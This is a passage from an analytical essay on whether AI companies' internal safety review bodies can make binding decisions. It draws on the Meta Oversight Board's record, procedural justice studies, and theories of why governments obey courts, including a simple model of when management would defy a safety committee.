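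David Weisburd and colleagues dealt with that problem in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022) by randomly dividing 120 high-crime places in three American cities into two groups. Half got officers with five days' training in how to listen, stay neutral, show respect and explain their motives, and the rest got officers without it. The trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and crime in their areas fell by 14 per cent relative to the others. Yet residents of the two sets of places did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were. Fair treatment seems to have changed people's behaviour without changing their belief in police legitimacy, which is awkward for Tyler's theory because that belief is supposed to explain the change.

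Jason Colquitt and colleagues (2001) found across 183 workplace studies that employees' sense of fair procedure correlated at about 0.6 with trust in the organisation. It correlated negatively with retaliation, such as theft, but only about half as strongly. Researchers therefore have better evidence that fair procedure improves attitudes than that it changes conduct, but whether a review body's decisions are final depends on how people act.

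### Designs for AI companies

Several writers have worked out how an AI company could meet these conditions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is among the most detailed of these works, and was written after early boards at Google and Axon had collapsed. It compares options for a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The biggest choice is whether the board sits inside or outside the company. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior management can disband it. An outside board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them would be liability for breach of contract.

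Schuett and colleagues would let members lose their seats only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of how they ruled. They think the board is more independent if it picks its own new members and if the company funds it several years in advance through a body such as a trust. They also warn that the board may be unable to act when it needs to if the quorum is too high or only the company can call an urgent meeting. If a launch may go ahead unless the board objects, a missed quorum has the same effect as an approval.

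Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, ask for more: irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, and published decisions with reasons. They would also clearly separate binding decisions from advice and require the company to respond publicly to both. The body should judge the company by standards the company can't change for convenience. The Oversight Board, to which both authors belong, relies partly on international human rights law. AI safety has no standards as settled as that law, so a panel would probably have to start from the company's own thresholds and object publicly if the company loosened them.

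Both authors have a stake in the subject, since the Oversight Board may seek work from other technology companies. Their criticism of Anthropic's trust is still fair. They objected to its secrecy and to the trustees' one-year terms. A trustee who must seek reappointment every year has a reason to avoid upsetting whoever reappoints her.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) draws on government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed funds itself with interest on securities it owns, and its governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause, so a president can't easily make it stimulate the economy before an election. Caputo would give OpenAI's SAG, and the technical team that reports to it, similar protection against removal. The board would ratify appointments, and a separate fund would pay for the work regardless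 of the company's growth.

Caputo's best argument is that the board relies on the SAG to learn that a model is dangerous, but the chief executive controls who sits on the SAG. If the SAG defers to the chief executive and finds nothing wrong, even a fully independent committee has no dispute to rule on. OpenAI had not taken Caputo's advice by the time of its 2025 framework. He accepts that protected safety staff would slow the company down, and that American courts were weakening independent agencies.

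### How Meta set up its Oversight Board

All these designs borrow from, or at least resemble, Meta's Oversight Board, which has operated since 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first suggested something like a Supreme Court for Facebook in April 2018, a little over a week before members of Congress questioned him about the company's conduct. The idea came from Noah Feldman, a law professor who wanted a counterweight to pressure for censorship. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) recounts that Zuckerberg promoted the board to the public mainly on its independence. He wrote that it would keep his own teams from making too many of the decisions and show that decisions weren't made for commercial reasons.

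Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of members decides which cases to hear. Members serve up to three terms of three years each, and have included former judges, a Nobel laureate, law professors and journalists. The charter allowed for forty members, but the Board settled on 26 as the practical limit. Members have contracts with a separate company. A trust pays for that company, and Meta funds the trust and appointed its trustees.

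Meta promised the Oversight Board $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it added $30 million, meant to last through 2027, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that put the 2024 pledge at $30 million or more a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut its funding, expected to cut it again, and had told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Meta then added $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this would secure the Board's work through 2028.

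This history shows that the advice to make funding irrevocable is incomplete. Meta can't take money back from the trust after a ruling it dislikes, but it decides whether to add more. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason to avoid antagonising Meta in the years before a renewal. An AI company could remove this pressure by endowing its review body at the start. Schuett and colleagues put the Oversight Board's annual budget at $20 million. At a return of 4 per cent, an endowment of $500 million would cover that indefinitely.

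The Board's binding power over Meta is narrow. Meta must carry out the Board's decision to restore or remove a particular post and, where technically and operationally feasible, apply it to identical posts in a similar context. The Board may also make policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. When Douek was writing, the Board could not review accounts, advertising, groups, features or the systems that determine how widely a post spreads. Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*, add that it can't review Meta's decisions to comply with local law. At first it also couldn't hear complaints about posts that Meta had left up. The charter provides no means of enforcing a decision, so Meta obeys because it has publicly promised to.

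### What Meta did with the rulings

By July 2026 the Board had issued over 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos write that, by the Board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board's annual report, which has the most detailed figures available, gives a similar figure of 74 per cent, but that includes recommendations on which Meta has only reported progress and ones that Meta describes as work it already does.

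| Status of recommendations | Shiffman and colleagues, December 2023 (242 issued) | Oversight Board, August 2025 (317 issued) |
|---|---|---|
| Published proof of full implementation | 17% | 60 (19%) |
| Published proof of partial implementation | 10% | 47 (15%) |
| Meta reports progress | 33% | 89 (28%) |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 19% | 47 (15%) |
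| Declined, omitted or reframed | 20% | 72 (23%) |

In August 2025 it could confirm that Meta had fully or partly carried out 107 of the Board's recommendations, about 34 per cent, up from 27 per cent in December 2023. The true share may well be higher, because the Board doesn't count changes that Meta can't or won't prove it made.

Neither column is an independent count. The earlier figures come from *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, which describes the Board's own tracking. Meta (2022) also reached 75 per cent in its count, by including recommendations whose feasibility it was still exploring. Nobody outside the two organisations appears to have published a full audit. An auditor would need internal data, and Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta often hesitates to give such data even to the Board. Recommendations to reword a policy made up about half of those the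 Board could verify in 2023. Recommendations on enforcement, which affect far more users, made up only 29 per cent of the verified group but nearly half of those in progress.

Some of the Board's recommendations did change what people could say. Meta used to remove most posts that called anyone on its list of dangerous people a "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". After Meta followed the Board's advice to relax this rule, the Board's analysts found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5 per cent. Douek objects that the Board mostly measures whether Meta has acted and seldom whether anyone is better off. Neither Meta nor the Board had published how widely Meta applied individual rulings to identical posts.

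The binding decisions have a better record. Douek, a severe critic, concluded that Meta had not captured the Board or kept overruling its decisions, two failures people had predicted. In its first year the Board overturned Meta's decisions in 70 per cent of its cases.

In 2023 the Board considered a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It issued a binding order to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. The same members had heard the same evidence and published their reasons in the same document, so a difference in fairness can't explain why Meta followed the order but not the recommendation. Meta had promised beforehand to obey binding orders, and removing the video was also much easier than suspending the accounts. The case doesn't show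 which of these mattered more.

### Trump's account and the rules of January 2025

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and referred the decision to the Board. In May the Board upheld the suspension but held that Facebook's rules did not allow an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. Within a month, Facebook set the suspension at two years, and Meta let Trump return in early 2023.

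The Board declined to decide whether Trump should get his account back, which was the question people most wanted settled. That weakens the case as a success for fair procedure, even though Meta referred its hardest decision to outsiders, accepted their criticism in public and met the deadline with months to spare. Douek sees a pattern in which the Board tells Meta that it decided badly without telling it what to decide. This protects the Board because it gives Meta no order to defy. An AI panel could do the same by finding a risk assessment inadequate and returning it to management, and would then have a perfect record of compliance without ever having stopped a model.

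The Board had also asked Facebook whether the design of its platform had helped spread Trump's claims about the election. Facebook declined to answer. The Board could rule on the posts but couldn't make the company explain the system that had spread them to millions of people. The equivalent at an AI company would be a panel that may rule on a chatbot's individual answers but has no say over the model's release.

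In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, allowing users, for example, to call gay people mentally ill. It also stopped scanning its platforms for less severe violations. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Oversight Board responded in April with decisions in individual cases and 17 recommendations about the overhaul. The Board had no power to delay or reverse the changes, which affected far more posts than all its rulings combined. Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) reports that a campaign group set up to watch the Board had already called on its members to resign.

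The Board's power was still limited in October 2026, when Meta removed the accounts of activists organising protests against Trump. Meta blamed an automated error, apologised and restored them. The Board criticised the company but had no ruling for Meta to obey. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that in the same week Brazil's top electoral court doubled a daily fine on Meta for failing to comply with an order about political content. A court that could fine Meta evidently had trouble getting it to comply as well.

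The Board's remit has grown a little. Since 2021 it has been able to hear complaints about posts that Meta leaves up, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) announced the Board's first review of how Meta disables accounts. Helfer and Land compare the Board with international human rights courts, which also depend on the consent and continued support of their creators. Defenders of fair procedure can reasonably hope that a body will earn enough respect on small cases to take on bigger ones. But each extension of the Board's remit needed Meta's agreement, and Meta made its largest policy change in years without asking the Board for a ruling.

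An AI panel's caseload would be easier to manage than the Board's. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Developers release only a few major models a year, so a panel could examine every one. But it would have to work much faster than the Board, which often missed its own deadlines.

### Procedure as a shield

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gave the best-known account of how fair-looking procedure can protect a company without changing what it does. Anti-discrimination laws in the United States banned discrimination by employers but were vague about how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which made them look compliant whether or not hiring or promotion changed. For *Internal Dispute Resolution*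 (1993), she, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed people who handled complaints at ten organisations. The handlers tended to treat discrimination complaints as problems of bad management or clashing personalities. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges had come to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

An AI company could follow the same path without anyone acting in bad faith. The safety team says that the model is too dangerous to release. A courteous review panel with a sound process treats this as a disagreement about monitoring, recommends a better dashboard and publishes its reasons. The company later cites the panel to legislators as proof that it already has oversight. Staff satisfaction with a panel is not a reliable sign that it works, since students in the experiment felt better after speaking even when it was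 too late to affect the outcome.

Douek also compares Meta to authoritarian governments, which sometimes allow judges real independence but keep politically important matters out of their courts. She thinks Meta gave its Oversight Board fairly strong independence within a very small remit. Even if the board's members are entirely honest, their reputations can make decisions they never see appear more legitimate.

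Edelman's argument doesn't justify dismissing every procedure a company creates. The "shaheed" change and the many times the Board overturned Meta are hard to explain as pure show. A better test of a procedure is whether people who disagree with management can bring a case themselves. Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to the Board without Meta's permission. An AI panel would lack even that protection if it heard only the disputes management sent it, so its rules should let a safety team file an objection and hold the launch until the panel has answered.

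### From litigants to executives

Most of the people in the procedural justice studies had little choice but to live with the result. A driver who loses in traffic court can't rewrite the traffic code or replace the judge, but a product executive who loses before a panel may be able to lobby for new thresholds or more commercially minded members. Marc Galanter described this advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). Parties who come before a court repeatedly can tolerate losing one case while they work on changing the rules for the next.

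The most useful evidence that the findings might carry over to AI companies comes from court-ordered arbitration. Litigants in American federal courts could reject an arbitrator's award and ask for a trial. Lind, Carol Kulik and colleagues found in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (1993) that litigants who thought the hearing had been fair were more likely to accept the award, and that this held for companies as well as individuals. But an AI company that holds back its best model may permanently lose customers to a rival, which is a less predictable loss than the known sum a company gives up when it settles an ordinary lawsuit.

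In a large number of experiments for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found, as earlier researchers had, that fair procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. If that holds for executives, a fair hearing would persuade them to accept a ruling that delays the company by two weeks, but probably not one that loses it a year's lead.

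Meta's experience can't settle the matter, because the Board has never had the power to impose an expensive ruling on the company. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. Meta was free to refuse the expensive changes the Board asked for, such as consistent labels on AI-generated videos, and Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026) reports that Meta had not agreed to many of them.

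The research may apply better to the engineers and researchers who would have to prepare the launch. Like the people Tyler interviewed, they don't control the institution that rules on them. Many care about their standing among colleagues on both sides of the dispute, and most have no sales target. If they think the panel heard everyone fairly, an executive who wants to work around its ruling will have more trouble finding people to help. But many also hold shares in the company, so a long enough delay would cost them money too.

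## The view that rulings hold only when outsiders back them

A court that rules against a government usually depends on that government to carry out the ruling. Alexander Hamilton made this point in *The Federalist 78* in 1788, while urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He wrote that judges have no influence over "either the sword or the purse" and need the executive's help to enforce their judgments. He found this reassuring, because such a weak branch could hardly threaten anyone's liberty. Yet governments mostly do obey the courts, and political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why.

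Many scholars have concluded that governments obey rulings because voters or other powerful groups would punish them if they didn't. Sceptics of legal powers and fair procedure explain obedience in AI companies the same way. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) orders the company to hold back a model that can hack, Sam Altman will comply as long as he expects the consequences of defiance to be worse than those of delay. The contract with the SSC helps only if someone will enforce it. A fair hearing helps mainly because outsiders are more willing to defend a committee they respect. On this view, it matters more whether the groups that can punish defiance think the committee is legitimate than whether the product lead it ruled against does.

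### Support that outlasts an unwelcome decision

A court gets little protection from people who back it only when they like the result. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support. People give specific support because they like what an institution has done lately. Diffuse support is a reservoir of goodwill that leads them to tolerate decisions they dislike. Someone who thinks the US Supreme Court decided an abortion case badly, but would still oppose a bill to strip the Court of its powers, gives it diffuse support.

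Researchers measure diffuse support for a court by asking people, for example, whether they would abolish a court that kept making decisions most people disagreed with. *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998) compared attitudes in 18 countries and found that Americans were not unique in their esteem for their highest court. People tended to give courts credit for decisions they liked without holding the others against them, so a court can build up goodwill even if it regularly disappoints people. Older courts were generally better at turning satisfaction with their decisions into diffuse support, which Gibson and colleagues thought was probably because they had had time to please one group after another. The surveys didn't follow any court over time, so this explanation is an inference.

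Valdini and Shortell (2019) describe a related idea, positivity theory, in which people support a court more as they become more familiar with it, even if they learn about it through decisions they oppose. Its main proponents, James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, attribute the effect partly to the robes, titles and ceremony people see whenever a court is in the news. An AI company's safety committee has no such ceremony, and most people have never heard of it.

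### When a government obeys

Goodwill can't protect a ruling if nobody finds out that the government has ignored it. Georg Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, combined public support and public awareness in a model of how a constitutional court and a parliamentary majority deal with each other. In outline, it works like this:

1. The majority passes a law, and someone challenges it in court.
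2. The judges uphold the law or strike it down. They want to enforce the constitution, but they lose standing if politicians ignore them and get away with it.
3. If the judges strike the law down, the majority complies or evades the ruling, perhaps by passing much the same law again.
4. If the majority evades the ruling, voters may or may not notice. If they notice and support the court, they punish the majority. Otherwise, the majority keeps its law at no cost.

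At the third step, the majority compares the value of the law with the likely punishment for evading the ruling, discounted by the chance that nobody notices. The judges can make the same calculation before they rule. If they expect the majority to get away with evasion, they have a reason to uphold a law they think is unconstitutional. The majority may also soften a bill it expects the court to strike down. A ruling is safe only if voters both support the court and are likely to notice evasion.

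German politicians have taken advantage when one of these conditions was missing. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a fixed payment to every political party that won at least 2 per cent of the vote. Two years later, parliament replaced it with a bonus of 0.30 German marks for each of the first five million votes a party won, which had much the same effect. Constitutional lawyers objected, but few voters study the details of party finance.

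In 1995 the same court ruled against a Bavarian regulation that required a crucifix in every state elementary classroom. This time the public noticed. More than 30,000 people demonstrated against the ruling in Munich, and over 700,000 signed a petition. Bavaria's parliament then passed a new rule that still required a cross in every classroom but added a vague compromise procedure for parents who objected. Voters knew what the politicians were doing, and many approved.

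In both cases, politicians claimed to be carrying out the ruling. The US Congress did something similar after *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress couldn't veto a government agency's decisions. Vanberg cites a count of more than 200 new statutes with such vetoes in the next ten years. A company that wanted to bypass its safety committee would probably also claim to be obeying it.

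Vanberg's model assumes that voters punish a government for defying a court they support. In *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson (2025) tested this with surveys in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland in July 2021. They asked people to imagine that the government had announced a strict month-long lockdown against a new wave of COVID-19. Some then read that the country's highest constitutional court had forbidden the lockdown and that the government was going ahead anyway. A comparison group read nothing about a court.

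Defying the court reduced acceptance of the government's action by 0.08 in the United States and 0.09 in Germany on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Hungary and Poland, where the ruling parties had taken control of the constitutional courts, defiance made no significant difference. Driscoll and colleagues compare an independent court to a fire alarm. Citizens who can't watch the government directly learn from the court's ruling that something is wrong, and because they all learn it at once, they can respond together.

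The results come from an imagined situation, and the researchers doubt that a penalty of this size would always deter a government. They also found that a court's approval of the lockdown didn't increase public acceptance in any of the four countries. If people react to safety committees in the same way, a company will gain less than it hopes from announcing that its committee has approved a launch. A review body would then be less useful as the kind of shield that Edelman and Douek worry about.

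### Worcester and Little Rock

Two American cases in which a state governor resisted the Supreme Court illustrate the mechanism. In the first, Georgia wanted the Cherokee nation's land and had extended its laws over it. The state imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living there without a licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that his conviction was void, but Georgia kept him in prison.

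According to a well-known story, President Andrew Jackson responded to a Supreme Court ruling against Georgia by saying of the chief justice, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." Vanberg (2004), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, calls the remark apocryphal. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley published it in 1864, almost two decades after Jackson's death. Jackson did write to a friend at the time that the decision was "still born". However, the Court had not ordered him to do anything, so it was Georgia that defied the ruling.

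Everyone who followed politics knew that Georgia was defying the ruling, but nobody with enough power to punish the state wanted to. Georgia's white voters wanted the Cherokee's land, and Jackson, who also wanted the Cherokee to leave, won re-election that autumn. The governor released Worcester in January 1833, after a separate dispute between South Carolina and the federal government gave Jackson's allies a reason to ease tensions in Georgia. Despite the ruling, federal troops began forcing the Cherokee out in 1838, and thousands died.

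In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. After a judge told him to stop interfering, Faubus withdrew the Guard, and a mob gathered at the school. President Dwight Eisenhower then took control of the Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers, who escorted the students inside. Eisenhower had shown little enthusiasm for desegregation, but he told the country on television that people's opinions of the Supreme Court's decision had no bearing on its enforcement. This is similar to the idea of diffuse support, which is people's willingness to accept an institution's rulings even when they disagree with them. He also complained that the scenes in Little Rock were helping America's enemies abroad.

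The school board later asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of the unrest. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court refused, and all nine justices signed an opinion saying that the Court's reading of the Constitution bound state officials. Faubus responded by closing the city's high schools for a year. They reopened after residents voted several segregationists off the school board and a federal court struck down the law he had used to close them. Arkansas voters re-elected Faubus four times after the 1957 confrontation.

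The Court had no soldiers in 1832 or in 1957. The main difference was that in 1957 a president was willing to act against the governor. Eisenhower secured compliance, in that the nine students got into the building, but the ruling was not final, because Faubus kept looking for ways around it and his voters rewarded him.

### The same calculation in a company

A simple version of Vanberg's condition can be applied to a company. Management complies with a ruling when

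p × B ≥ C

where p is the chance that outsiders find out about defiance, B is the cost they would then impose on the company, and C is the cost of obeying.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that holding back the hacking model would cost OpenAI $400 million in lost sales (C), and that customers, investors and officials would impose losses of $1 billion (B) if they learned that the company had launched it against the SSC's order. The expected cost of defiance is $300 million if p is 0.3, so management launches, and $600 million if p is 0.6, so management obeys. The break-even value of p is C divided by B, or 0.4.

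The value of p depends heavily on how many people know about the order. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one talks is about 26 per cent (1 minus 0.99 to the thirtieth power). It passes the break-even point at 51 people and reaches about 63 per cent at 100. Real employees don't decide independently, since one disclosure may encourage others to talk and one dismissal may deter them. Still, a manager considering defiance would first restrict who could read the committee's decisions, because having fewer readers makes a leak less likely.

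C can also change. In the American part of the lockdown experiment, people's acceptance of the president's decision was 0.14 higher when he backed down than when he defied the Court. A company that obeys publicly may earn some trust of this kind, which would offset part of its lost sales. But the person deciding may not bear the company's costs. An executive whose career depends on the launch may defy a ruling even if this is bad for shareholders.

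The formula's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because one can always infer that B was high if the company obeyed or that p was low if it didn't. For example, it easily fits Meta's response to its Oversight Board over Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister. Removing one video did Meta little harm and a refusal would have been obvious, whereas suspending his accounts might have done Meta considerable harm in Cambodia. But nobody estimated these quantities beforehand. To test the theory, a researcher would have to estimate them before a dispute and then see whether the company behaved as predicted.

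### Who could make a company pay

An AI review body could draw on at least seven constituencies, which differ in what they know and how they can hurt the company.

| Constituency | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Test results, internal objections, launch plans | Refuse the work, resign, alert outsiders |
| Investors | Company filings, and private briefings for large holders | Sell shares, withhold new money, sue |
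| Customers | The product and published safety reports | Cancel contracts, demand assurances |
| Insurers | Answers to their questions before they offer cover | Raise prices, exclude risks, refuse cover |
| Attorneys general | Documents they can demand by law or agreement | Investigate, go to court |
| Legislators | Testimony, complaints from staff | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change the law |
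| The public | News reports | Stop using the product, put pressure on the others |

Staff see the most, and they can act before a launch. OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave, but they used it against the board, to get Altman back. Fear or money can also keep them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Kelsey Piper reported it for *Vox*. Such a promise reduces p even if nobody hides a particular launch.

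Investors usually gain from an early launch, so they have little direct interest in defending a halt. They may care much more about being misled. If a listed company assured investors that it followed its safety procedures, then secretly ignored them and its shares fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for fraud. But the threat of a lawsuit protects a ruling only if the company has made a clear enough promise to obey it.

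Most individual customers will never read a safety committee's decision. A bank or hospital group that spends millions on a model can ask for contract terms such as a right to be told about any halt that affects the product. Its threat to leave would be weak, though, unless it had another supplier to turn to.

Insurers already help enforce the rulings of private bodies in shipping. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, inspect ships and certify that their hulls and machinery meet technical standards. A surveyor can't keep a ship in port, but a ship that loses its certificate normally loses its hull insurance too, and customers are reluctant to hire it. Governments also require these certificates. The system is imperfect because shipowners pay the societies, and some have switched to a more lenient one.

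An insurer of AI companies could similarly make cover depend on the company obeying its safety committee. However, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. An insurer that excludes these losses has no reason to care whether the company obeys its committee.

Attorneys general can penalize a company heavily, and California's attorney general already has an agreement with OpenAI that covers its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They are usually elected, so their willingness to act may depend on whether voters care. Legislators can do even more, but a new law will almost certainly come too late to affect the model in dispute. The public mostly acts through these officials, or by making customers and staff uncomfortable about being associated with the company.

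A committee that wants its halts to hold needs support among the people OpenAI relies on, such as the engineers who run its training and the companies that buy its models. Support from people who are merely hostile to the company is not enough. In an interview for Grossmann (2025), *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, Michael Nelson, one of the researchers behind the lockdown experiment, described a new survey about Donald Trump. Trump lost no support among Democrats for ignoring a court, because they already opposed what he was doing. Only Republicans could punish him by withdrawing their support. Similarly, a campaigner who has never used an OpenAI product can't cancel a subscription.

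Even the employees who would back a ruling have to act together. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses to prepare a launch, but not two hundred, and each engineer has to guess what the others will do. A published order to halt gives them an obvious point at which to refuse. If the committee only expresses "concerns" in a private memo, employees may disagree for weeks about whether the company has crossed a line.

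### When the backers are wrong

Outsiders may punish a company for obeying a good ruling. Bavarian voters supported the politicians who evaded the crucifix decision, and Georgia's voters wanted Cherokee land. *Public Awareness and the Behavior of Unpopular Courts* shows with a formal model that publicity can encourage a government to defy a court that voters dislike, and reports supporting evidence from European Union court rulings. If OpenAI's customers were impatient for the hacking model, announcing the halt might make it harder to sustain.

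Sceptics can reply that they are explaining why companies obey rulings and have never claimed that those rulings are right. They can add that anyone who distrusts a committee's present backers should look for better ones. Hospitals and power companies that attackers might target with the model have more reason to defend a halt than customers waiting to buy the model, but they would need some way to affect OpenAI's income or legal position. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means nobody can judge from public support whether a committee deserves to be obeyed.

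A committee that depends on outside support may also start to make rulings to please outsiders. Hamilton wanted judges to keep their posts during good behaviour because he feared that judges chosen by the people would "consult popularity". There is some evidence that courts consider whether their rulings are likely to hold. According to *Pushing boundaries*, Vanberg's work suggests that the German court holds back when the public probably wouldn't notice defiance of its rulings, and Hall and Ura (2015) found that the US Supreme Court is less likely to strike down important laws that current lawmakers support. A committee that behaved this way would be least willing to rule against the company's most valuable models.

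The lockdown experiment offers a partial answer. Governments lost support for defiance only in the two countries with independent courts, so a committee that visibly chased popularity would risk losing the backing it wanted. However, a committee can quietly avoid unpopular decisions. If it approves a model that it would have stopped had it been deciding in private, outsiders see only an approval, and nobody at the company has a reason to complain.

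Management may also be able to openly change the committee's membership. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, mentions that Arizona's governor signed a law in 2016 that expanded the state's supreme court from five judges to seven, over the chief justice's objection. The governor won re-election two years later. Adding two friendly members to a safety committee would probably cause much less outrage than launching a model the committee had blocked, because no single act would count as defiance. Backers who want to protect a committee's rulings therefore have to defend its membership as well.

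### Obedience without a threat

Most people who obey a ruling don't first weigh the likely consequences of disobeying it. An engineer may refuse to skip a release check because that is how competent engineers behave, and a company lawyer may refuse to approve a breach of contract even if no one would find out. Tyler's Chicago interviews suggest that fear of punishment isn't the only reason people obey the law.

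Strong versions of the strategic theory also have trouble explaining why politicians attack judges, as Arizona's example suggests they do. *Efficacious judging on apex courts* points out that in these versions such attacks never happen, because judges foresee what would provoke one and avoid it. Since attacks do happen, at least one side must misjudge the other or care about something else.

Defenders of the outsiders' view can accept this by adding a term, N, for the burden defiance puts on the people involved even if it stays secret, such as guilt, lost self-respect or the trouble of finding colleagues willing to help. Management then obeys when p × B + N is at least C. In the earlier illustration, with p at 0.3, p × B was $100 million less than C. Professional norms could close that gap if managers would give up $100 million to avoid breaking them, which seems possible for a short delay.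 If obeying costs several billion dollars, the norms would have to be extraordinarily strong, and sceptics are probably right that outside pressure then matters more.

Finally, courts took a long time to earn the support that makes this mechanism work. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court held that it could refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, but it issued no order that the government could disobey. The Court did not strike down another federal statute until 1857. Georgia defied the Court more than forty years after its first session. OpenAI's committee dates only from 2024, and a developer releases only a few major models a year, so the committee has had little chance to build support by pleasing one group after another.

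A new committee can gain some support by appointing people whom staff and officials already trust, or by reaching an agreement with an insurer or a large customer. It can also raise p much faster than it can build goodwill. For example, it could publish every halt order on the day it was issued, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and let all staff check planned launches against those orders. But in the illustration, even certain discovery would not deter management if B were below $400 million. So a new committee would do well to find out which customers, investors or officials would act on a breach before it issues an order that costs the company that much.

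## The view that the state must have the last word

Attackers might use OpenAI's hacking model against hospitals and power companies, which have little influence over OpenAI but do have governments to represent them. According to the fourth view, only a government can decide on their behalf whether OpenAI may take that risk, however carefully the SSC has considered it.

### People who never agreed

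Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether one of them may keep dynamite in his shed, and they ask a retired judge to decide. Her decision binds them because they both promised to accept it, but it doesn't bind the family next door, whose house would burn too. If the family complains, the neighbours can't reply that the judge has already settled the matter.

The SSC is in much the same position as the judge. OpenAI's product lead accepted the committee's jurisdiction when she took her job, and investors accepted it when they bought into a company with that structure. But a patient who loses an operation because someone used the model to shut down a hospital's network never accepted it. The other three views don't solve this problem. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and a fair hearing gives only the people who took part a reason to comply. Outside supporters may be able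 to make the company obey, but they can't consent on the patient's behalf.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about property in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that one person's will can't impose a duty on everyone else, even if that person judges well, because the others would then live under a private judgement. Only a common will under public law can impose such a duty. On this reasoning, better members or better evidence wouldn't fix the SSC's defect, which is that it is private.

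However, hardly anyone has consented to the state either. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in its territory to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Defenders of the fourth view therefore do better to rely on accountability than on literal consent. A resident who thinks a regulator has approved a dangerous model can vote against the government, complain to a legislator or perhaps go to court, but she can do nothing comparable about the SSC. A patient in Nairobi can't vote in American elections, though, so an American approval doesn't settle the question for him.

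People also routinely impose risks on strangers, for example by driving. Governments mostly handle this with general rules and leave individual decisions to private people. In June 2026 Amodei compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. These comparisons imply different government powers. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can force a recall afterwards, while a new drug or aircraft design needs official approval first. Amodei's main comparison was to aviation, with inspections before an AI model ships, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

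The argument from consent is much stronger against approvals than against refusals. If the SSC approves the hacking model, strangers bear a risk they never accepted, whereas blocking it only means that OpenAI declines to sell something, which any company may do. So the argument supports giving the state the last word on approvals, but not on refusals. A government that wanted the model for its own network defence would need a different argument for overturning a refusal.

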